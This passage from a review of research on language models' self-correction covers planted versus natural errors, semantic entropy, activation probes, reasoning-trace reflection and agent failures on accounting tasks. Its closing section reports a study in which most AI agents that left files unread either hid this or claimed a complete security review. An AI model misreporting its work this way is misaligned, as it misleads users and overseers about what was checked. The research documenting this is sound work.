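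Gemini caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so the reason may be that Gemini's errors were harder to find, not that Gemini favoured its own work. However, both models were more likely to accept correct steps when they had written them. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's.

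### Training on planted errors

Tsui argues that models rarely correct themselves because the usual training examples, written by people or other models, show polished answers without false starts. If so, training on more corrections should help. To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from a collection that includes errors and their corrections. The model's blind spot rate fell by 76%. It corrected 36% of the school mathematics errors planted in its own part of the conversation, up from 2%, even though over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics.

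Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted errors in the training examples. In one example, which multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 step by step, the correct solution adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered version gives 106,252, then a line stating that this is a mistake, then the right sum. The researchers trained the models to write that line and the correction, but not the wrong sum. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors.

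Researchers trained three models on solutions to multiplication problems and four-by-four sudoku puzzles that included planted errors, and trained a twin of each model on correct solutions only. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training with planted errors raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. In sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and made no difference for the third.

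To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and checked whether the model flagged the mistake in the next line. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors the twin had made. In sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did best in multiplication, where it flagged 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones.

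In a quarter of the cases that Qwen failed to correct there, it wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues say that models almost always repeated the wrong step when they flagged an error without correcting it, but their figures for Qwen in multiplication don't support this. Of every 100 natural errors, Qwen flagged 38 without correcting them and repeated about 15, so it repeated at most 40% of those it flagged but didn't correct. Still, a model that flags a mistake and then repeats it has detected the error, or at least learned to say so, without being able to correct it.

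For at least 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries, so unfamiliar errors can't explain the poor results. The models had trained on the right kind of error, but in calculations they could do correctly. A model that can add 9,872 and 86,380 gets a different answer when it checks a planted 106,252, whereas a model that made that mistake itself may well repeat it when checking.

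Wu and colleagues had expected better results on sudoku, because a move is easier to check than to find. Training did help two of the models more on sudoku, but Qwen's detection of natural errors collapsed. Some of the errors were legal moves that the puzzle did not yet force, so a quick check against the rules would not reveal them.

Tsui's 76% may not hold for natural errors, because Tsui used only planted errors to measure the benefit of training. Wu and colleagues' models also became good at catching planted errors, but that ability largely failed to carry over to natural ones.

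### Training on a model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own errors. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward, usually for a correct final answer. If it made an error in one of those attempts and then corrected it, training strengthens the correction too.

Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, SCoRe, in 2024. It uses reinforcement learning over several turns to teach a model to revise its own earlier answers. Wu and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that a model trained on corrections collected in advance can be poor at correcting the errors it later makes.

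Reinforcement learning has since become the standard way to produce reasoning models, and these have little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. The table shows the share of errors each model corrected when they were planted in its own part, averaged over the three levels. The two versions of each Qwen model differ only in whether its reasoning mode is on.

| Without and with reasoning | Without | Without, plus "Wait" | With |
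|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and its reasoning version | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Adding "Wait" brought the models without reasoning close to those with it, and sometimes slightly above. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on this test must therefore come from a habit of rechecking, which a single word can prompt in models that lack it. The Qwen models had been trained to reason, but they still ignored most of the planted errors when reasoning mode was off.

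It isn't clear that the habit requires reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate 600,000 reasoning traces. That model corrected 92% of the school mathematics errors planted in its own part, slightly more than in the user's. Wu and colleagues conclude that their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been "uniquely effective" at producing self-correction, but they ran no reinforcement learning. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, then count how many of its own natural errors each copy catches and how many correct steps it rejects.

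## What repeated answers and internal activations reveal

A developer can look for a model's errors by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes a text. Neither method depends on the model writing that it was wrong, so either might catch errors that a written self-critique misses. Most of the studies below use errors that models made themselves, which avoids the main weakness of planted errors.

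### Errors that repeat in every sample

When a model has only weak evidence for an answer, it tends to give different answers on different runs. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a minor composer was born. If it answers 1834 four times, 1843 three times and 1838 three times, most of those answers must be wrong. If it answers 1843 every time, it appears to know. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. A program groups the answers by meaning, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, and then calculates

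H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The scattered answers score 1.09 and the unanimous ones 0. A high score is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The weakness of this method is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer, sampled 15 more at random, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They called every other error inconsistent.

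Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions from the SciQ collection, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling cannot reveal.

To compare methods of detection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one for each kind, and added correct answers to both. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the AUROCs were:

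| | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy collapses largely because of how it is defined. If every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. A detector that used the same samples could reach 0.5 at best.

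The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that those methods will fail. The true-or-false judgement, the simplest form of self-critique, scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones, across four models and two sets of questions. Self-critique is therefore weaker on the errors that resampling also misses, which limits how much a developer gains by combining the two.

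The last row of the table relies on the fact that different models seldom share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same one consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the answer to a second model, trained a probe on its activations, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

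The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was set to the value that worked best on separate data. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding either of two models with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. Because the method relies on a second model, its success is little evidence of what the first model could have detected alone.

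### How training and reasoning make errors more uniform

A model is first trained to predict text and then to behave as an assistant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after the second stage on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95% were ten or more times as common after the second stage. The factor is uncertain because two of their analyses give different counts for the earlier versions (for example, 50 and 92 such errors for Qwen3-8B). When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question with a confident error, 68.4% of those errors came back unchanged.

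They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before this training to 0.51 after it. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' results, where semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors in models with the same kind of training. The lower figure may apply only to confident errors.

Reasoning has a similar effect on the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the learned parameters were identical in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would match. If a model gives six wrong answers to a problem, four of them 12 and two of them 15, the probability is

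(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 47%

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. It rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice, so it was not just a result of the reasoning mode leaving only the hardest problems unsolved.

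But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which most answers were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement between samples remained a good signal overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the smaller model on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.95 without reasoning. Developers can still use disagreement to find errors in reasoning models, but they should expect more of the remaining wrong answers to agree with one another.

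The probability of the final answer was less dependable. When Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals, a high probability counted in favour of the smaller model's answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This is probably because the reasoning trace largely determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability measures how strongly the trace points to that answer, whether or not it is right.

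Consistency across different questions can also be misleading. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark scores.

### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A rule-based mistake may well be a self-consistent error, because the familiar pattern that causes it is present every time someone asks the question. The closest tests of this idea use well-known puzzles with a detail changed, like the bat-and-ball problem described earlier.

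In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

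In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The better the models could recite a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it, and the less likely they were to solve the altered version. This is close to what James Reason meant by "strong but wrong", and it is better evidence than Alexander's pilots could provide, because the researchers measured how familiar each problem was.

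Fascendini and colleagues tested the models without their reasoning modes. Reasoning would probably have prevented some of these mistakes, but in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even models that reasoned first gave the original puzzle's solution to an altered puzzle about a fifth of the time. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models also confidently reproduced memorised solutions when given 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles.

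All the models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* did better when the researchers put the altered puzzle in an unfamiliar setting. So the models could do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them away from it. This suggests that a model might catch more of these mistakes by first restating the problem in new words than by rereading it. The researchers did not test this, because they did not ask the models to check their answers.

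### What Gemma's activations contain before it gives a verdict

Kumaran and colleagues examined a model's internal activations between its answer and its verdict. In the trivia experiment described earlier, when Gemma 3 27B first answered, it also chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It gave its verdict, Y or N, in response to a separate prompt and could read it when writing its second answer.

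The prompt that asked for the verdict contained the question and the answer, then a line break, then the instruction to check the answer. The activations at the line break could therefore reflect only the question and the answer. The researchers trained a probe to predict Gemma's verdict from those activations.

Gemma accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers. The probe separated the wrong answers it would accept from those it would flag with an AUROC of 0.96 (0.89 in another analysis by the same researchers), while the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities reached only 0.72. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely settled before it was asked for one.

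The probe predicted Gemma's verdict, which was often wrong, so this does not show that Gemma detected errors it did not report. When Gemma was about to accept an error, its activations mostly indicated that it would accept it. Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Two other results are better evidence of unreported information. Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted, and a probe predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the output signals. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe also weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61, while the output signals did no better than chance. On a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC for this prediction was higher, at 0.68.

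### Wrong answers from another source

The researchers also had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions, and asked Gemma to judge these in place of its own:

| Wrong answer | Accepted by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible substitute | 31% |
| Substitute on the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Substitute from an unrelated field | 2% |

The first two rows do not establish that Gemma favours its own answers, because they cover different sets of questions. Gemma's own wrong answers all come from questions it had failed, while the substitutes cover all 1,929 questions, and Gemma could answer most of those correctly. When Gemma replaced a substitute, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced its own wrong answer. A fair test of favouritism would use substitutes only for questions Gemma had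 answered wrongly.

The experiment shows that Gemma has no general bias against answering N. It accepts errors mainly when they are plausible to it, and its own errors are bound to be among the most plausible.

### Whether Gemma uses the signal

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the activations at the line break affect the verdict by altering them directly. On 1,000 questions, they first replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions. This nearly eliminated error detection, reducing d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time (layers are successive stages of processing, and Gemma has 62). Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

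The line break therefore carries enough information for most of Gemma's error detection, but Gemma doesn't need it. Overwriting only the line break with an average hardly changed detection. Overwriting the last token of the answer in the early and middle layers eliminated detection. At layer 27, overwriting that token alone left a d′ of 0.82, while overwriting both positions left 0.31. The two positions apparently hold some of the same information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

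Probes could also predict the verdict from the activations at two positions after the line break, but restoring the activations there recovered nothing. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

A signal that reliably indicates errors may not help correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect false answers from a model's activations, but that steering did not correct them. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes, to try to improve its answers.

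### Probes on errors that resampling misses

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether probes can find errors that a model repeats in every sample. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered questions that required a calculation from figures in company filings. Wang then drew eight more answers to each question and examined the cases where all eight agreed with the first. On the larger of two question sets, 15% to 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model.

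Probes separated the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best single output signal, such as a token probability or the model's true-or-false judgement, reached 0.55 to 0.62. Reviewers who could inspect only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers would find 40% of its unanimous errors using the probe and 23% using the model's own judgement.

Wang's control experiments show that probes respond partly to something other than the error. In a smaller test, a probe reached 0.625 on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters. Since that copy had learned nothing, the probe must have picked up superficial features of the text. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for the other results.

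Probes also reached 0.70 to 0.73 on the activations from just before the model began to write its answer. The model had not yet made an error, so these probes must have detected which questions it was likely to get wrong. Including the answer added 0.04 for two of the models and almost nothing for the third. A probe trained on one set of financial questions scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower on the other set, where it usually did worse than the output signals.

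Unusually, Wang also sorted the unanimous errors by type. The ranges cover the three models, and the last column combines all the output signals:

| | Share of unanimous errors | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation from the right figures | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| A needed figure missing from the reasoning | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
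| Right size, wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |

These types do not correspond to Reason's kinds, because the first includes both arithmetic slips and mistakes in choosing an operation, such as dividing by the wrong year's figure. But the table shows that a model can repeat an error consistently even when the text contains all the evidence against it. The prediction that models would catch most of their slips assumed that a model would seldom make the same slip twice, but some of these errors recurred nine times in a row.

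The advantage of probes seems to be limited to such cases. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, added activations to a strong combination of output signals, and the AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. In the study of financial questions, the probe's lead over a similar combination was 0.11 to 0.16 on unanimous answers but only 0.02 to 0.08 on all answers. Many errors already show in the output, so activations add little on average even if they help detect the rest.

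### Recovering from an error without mentioning it

Models can also reach the right answer after an error without mentioning it, as Chen and colleagues saw in their experiments with planted claims. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied these silent recoveries in four reasoning models by planting an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning trace.

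In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there, calculated that ten eggs were left and ended its trace with $20 a day. Its final answer used the correct sum, seven, which left nine eggs and earned her $18.

On school mathematics, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered silently in 20% of cases and openly in 43%. Someone reading only the DeepSeek models' traces would have thought the errors had gone unnoticed.

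Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally, and they tested two other explanations. The models also recovered on newly written problems, so they had not simply memorised the answers. When the researchers hid the question, the DeepSeek models still recovered silently in 41% to 67% of cases, so the models were not ignoring the trace and solving the problem again from the question.

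A third possible explanation is that a model that writes out the solution for its final answer may redo the sum correctly without detecting the error in the trace. It could do this even with the question hidden, because the trace contained the sum 3 + 4. Li proposed the same explanation for models that corrected more errors than they recognised.

The researchers' next experiment provides stronger evidence of an internal signal. They averaged a model's activations while it wrote a correct final answer after a faulty trace, then subtracted the average after a sound trace. They call the difference a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it included "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

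Adding this vector to a model's activations made it better at finding errors in solutions written by others, and subtracting it made it worse. On the mathematics solutions in ProcessBench, adding it increased the share of flawed solutions in which the models found the error by about 5 percentage points. On the problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted. These changes show that the pattern influences what the model does, which a probe does not show. But the added vector also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions in some tests, so part of the effect may be that the model flags errors more readily.

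Silent recovery was rare when the models made the errors themselves. Phan and colleagues give 1.9% as the highest rate, but that is a share of all problems, and the trace was already right on the great majority of them. The models recovered from between 0% and 11% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer. This is still far below the rate for planted errors and similar to the 4% to 11% of natural errors that the small models in Tsui's study corrected.

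### Why some errors leave a weaker trace

Activations contain information about errors that models do not report, but Tan and colleagues' probes did clearly worse on self-consistent errors. One explanation, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

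In one example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. His name and the city often appear together in the texts that models learn from, so the model is drawing on a real and strong association, but it is the wrong one for this question. When asked about someone it has learned nothing about, the model has no such association and can only guess.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues stopped information about the person or thing in the question from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Of the 8,787 errors that Llama 3 8B made, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers were:

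| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of probe | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The sorting method guarantees some of this difference, because it selects errors that resemble correct answers in one respect. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in measurements that did not depend on the sorting, such as how strongly the model represented the question's subject.

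The value of 0.49 means the model gave associated errors about as much probability as correct answers. This matches the third prediction, about rule-based mistakes, although these were questions of fact, not altered puzzles. It also fits the expectation that a model would confidently repeat a firmly learned falsehood. The other errors fit the first half of the fourth prediction, that a model may have grounds to doubt an answer it never learned. Those grounds are in its activations and token probabilities, whether or not its written verdict reflects them.

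*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also links the internal signal to what a model has learned. The signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, but comes from patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't.

Associated errors probably account for many self-consistent errors, since a strong association is likely to produce the same answer in every sample. In line with this, Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods have trouble with associated errors. But the two groups cannot be identical, because Tan and colleagues' probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same kind of question, well above the 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Some errors that a model repeats every time must therefore leave a fairly clear internal trace.

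The financial errors may be among them. Wang's probe for Qwen3-8B did almost as well on unanimous answers (0.77) as on all answers (0.79), whereas the score of Tan and colleagues' probe for Llama fell from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. In the financial questions, unlike the trivia questions, the prompt contains the figures that contradict a wrong answer, so the model can process them.

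Training a model to decline questions it would get wrong runs into the same difficulty. After training on associated errors, Llama declined only 33% of new questions that led to such errors. After training on the other errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to those, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Associated errors were also most common on well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

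## Failures recorded in reasoning traces and agent work

Most of the experiments so far used short questions with known answers. Models now also do longer work, writing thousands of words of reasoning before they answer or acting as agents that report back to a user. In longer work, an early wrong assumption can affect many later steps, and the model has more instructions to lose track of. Researchers have begun to examine records of this work and count what the models checked, what went wrong and what the models told the user.

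### How often rechecking changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a trace arrived at a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models generated 17% to 48% of their tokens after the first answer, which raised their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

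These percentages are shares of all reflections, not of the model's errors, so they are not detection rates. The human-judged sample contained 426 possible answers in 100 traces, or about three reflections per trace after the first answer. Suppose the first answer is right in 80 of those traces and the model corrects three of the 20 wrong ones. It has then corrected 15% of its wrong answers, but corrections make up only about 1% of the reflections. If only half of the first answers were right, the same three corrections would be 6% of the errors. Reflection can therefore look useless because there is little to correct, and the models reflected more on the easier problems.

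Checks of single steps seem to find more errors. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in traces from four models, separating rechecks, in which a model verifies a result it already has, from rethinks, in which it changes its approach. A recheck can expose a slip, but fixing a wrong plan usually takes a rethink. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, so roughly one in ten found an error. The researchers counted corrections only among rechecks, so we can't tell whether rethinks fix mistakes more often.

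In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 reasoning traces depend on one another. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. Corrected steps were more likely than the originals to be right and to contribute to a right final answer. Reasoning models therefore catch some of their errors within a few steps, before they reach an answer. Allwood's participants also caught most of their errors while working and very few in routine checks.

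A lot of revision can also be a sign of a wrong answer. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), traces on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition usually began to backtrack after about 2,000 words if they ended in a right answer, and after about 3,000 if they ended in a wrong one. The wrong traces were also about five times as likely to be backtracking in their final stretch. Such counts depend on how researchers recognise a revision. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait" and "actually", but warns that this is a surface measure and not a count of real revisions.

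Two studies report different findings on what happens to early errors, but the findings are compatible. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes 601 traces with wrong answers and reports that early errors typically carried through to the end. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models did not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. The findings can both hold because a set of traces with wrong answers contains mainly the errors that carried through.

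Models can repeat a failure even after reflecting on it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task, then let them reflect and try again. Their pass rates rose, but across 567 attempts after reflection, they repeated the original kind of failure 85% of the time. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others.

### What goes wrong in accounting work

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine models 160 tasks from the monthly bookkeeping of ten invented companies. The models had to find the relevant files among dozens and could use spreadsheets, program code and accounting software. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56% of the experts' grading criteria on average. The researchers then took 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and had a language model sort the failures:

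| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures classified | 24 | 28 | 22 |
| Reasoning | 79% | 75% | 59% |
| Incomplete search or missed instructions | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Use of tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Muse Spark, a model from Meta, appears more prone to incomplete searches and dropped requirements than the other two models, but its 36% is only eight failures, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

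Many of the reasoning failures were mistakes in Reason's sense. Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted funds because it mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission. GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of hotel room-nights but first subtracted the rooms that were out of order. In seven of the 74 cases, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it, which is closer to a lapse.

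This pattern seems to support Li's hypothesis that strong models err more in their approach than in their arithmetic. But the benchmark's designers kept the sets of tasks on which three strong models had scored worst, and they let models use software for the arithmetic. Both choices would lead to more mistakes in approach and fewer arithmetic slips, however strong the model.

### A wrong assumption that survived its checks

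Benchek and colleagues describe one run by Muse Spark 1.1 in detail. When a law firm pays a client's costs and expects to recover the money later, it should record the payment as an asset until it does. The firm in this run uses account 1300 for these payments, but it had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense in account 5000. The model had to compare the firm's list of client advances with its accounts and check whether each cost was in the right account.

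The model read the list and the accounts, then searched for costs in the Whitfield case and found the outside lawyers' bills. A few turns later, it noted that it had found bills only for Whitfield and raised the possibility that the firm had wrongly expensed costs in other cases. This was the right kind of error to look for, but it was in the Whitfield case, which the model had stopped checking.

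In its final answer, the model reported that the list and account 1300 both stood at zero and therefore agreed. It also reported that comparisons with the firm's trust account, its case-management software and a settlement had passed. It proposed only one correction, relabelling three payments totalling $2,950. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria and missed the $23,500.

According to Benchek and colleagues, the model's main failure was never opening the document that authorised the firm to recover these fees. It then treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. Matching balances are usually a good sign, so this second failure resembles a rule-based mistake. But if the firm had also left the fees off its list of advances, the error itself would have made both balances zero. Barker's nurses had the same problem when they checked a patient's record against the medication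 card they had used to write it.

The published account includes six of the run's 19 turns, so it doesn't show exactly when the model settled on its assumption. It does show that more checking would not have been enough. The model made 41 tool calls, and the decisive evidence was in a file it could have opened at any time. Unlike a model that answers from a prompt, an agent can have access to evidence that it hasn't read.

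### How common omissions are

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* provides the best evidence that lapses are common. It covers about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. A language model compared each wrong answer with correct ones and named the first major error. "Missing Required Element" was the second most common of 17 categories, behind logic errors and ahead of computation errors. When the researchers read examples, they mostly found answers that addressed only part of the question or ignored a stated constraint.

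Some of these omissions may not be lapses, since a model may leave something out because it misunderstood the request. The ranking also doesn't show how often models notice omissions, because the labels identify the first error in an answer, and a later failure to catch it would not count separately.

A model can break a requirement even when it mentions it. In *Illusions of reflection*, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying questions from an existing test but chose one of those questions anyway. During long tasks, the model may also lose access to the requirement. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that when earlier instructions no longer fit into the text a model can process, nothing signals the loss, because the model has no access to the missing text. The prediction that a checklist would help models catch lapses assumed that they could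 still access the requirements.

### Where people and models differ

LeGris and colleagues, who searched for programs that reproduce wrong answers to grid puzzles, also compared the kinds of error that people and models make. Programs that matched people's errors skipped a single drawing or recolouring step in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% to 9% for programs that matched models' errors. The programs that matched models' errors more often contained extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles, while puzzle difficulty was more consistent across models.

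These figures say little about slips, because the researchers had filtered the human answers to leave out errors that probably came from carelessness in execution. They are more informative about wrong rules. The most common error for people and models alike was to pick the wrong feature, such as an object's position when its rarity was what mattered. Among the models, this kind of error became more dominant as accuracy rose:

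| | Puzzles solved | Errors from picking the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 25% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 64% |

The stronger models' wrong rules were also more likely to fit some of the puzzle's examples, with 20% doing so for GPT-OSS at low effort and 40% for Qwen. When people's wrong rules fitted only some examples, they matched the first ones more than twice as often as the last, which suggests that people settled on a rule early and stopped testing it. Among the models, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar preference for the first examples.

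In another 7% of Qwen's errors, the rule fitted every example but still gave the wrong answer to the puzzle, so checking the rule against the examples could not have exposed the error.

### Reporting unfinished work as done

An agent's final report is a form of self-critique, since it tells the user whether the work is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with what the agents had done. The researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems, and asked them to describe how they had done the review. Each model could process enough text at once to take in all the files. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

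Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user in those runs:

| | Runs with unread files | Admitted it | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
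| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users were warned. The agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 2% of the others. Most of the missed defects were therefore ones for which the agents had not read all the evidence.

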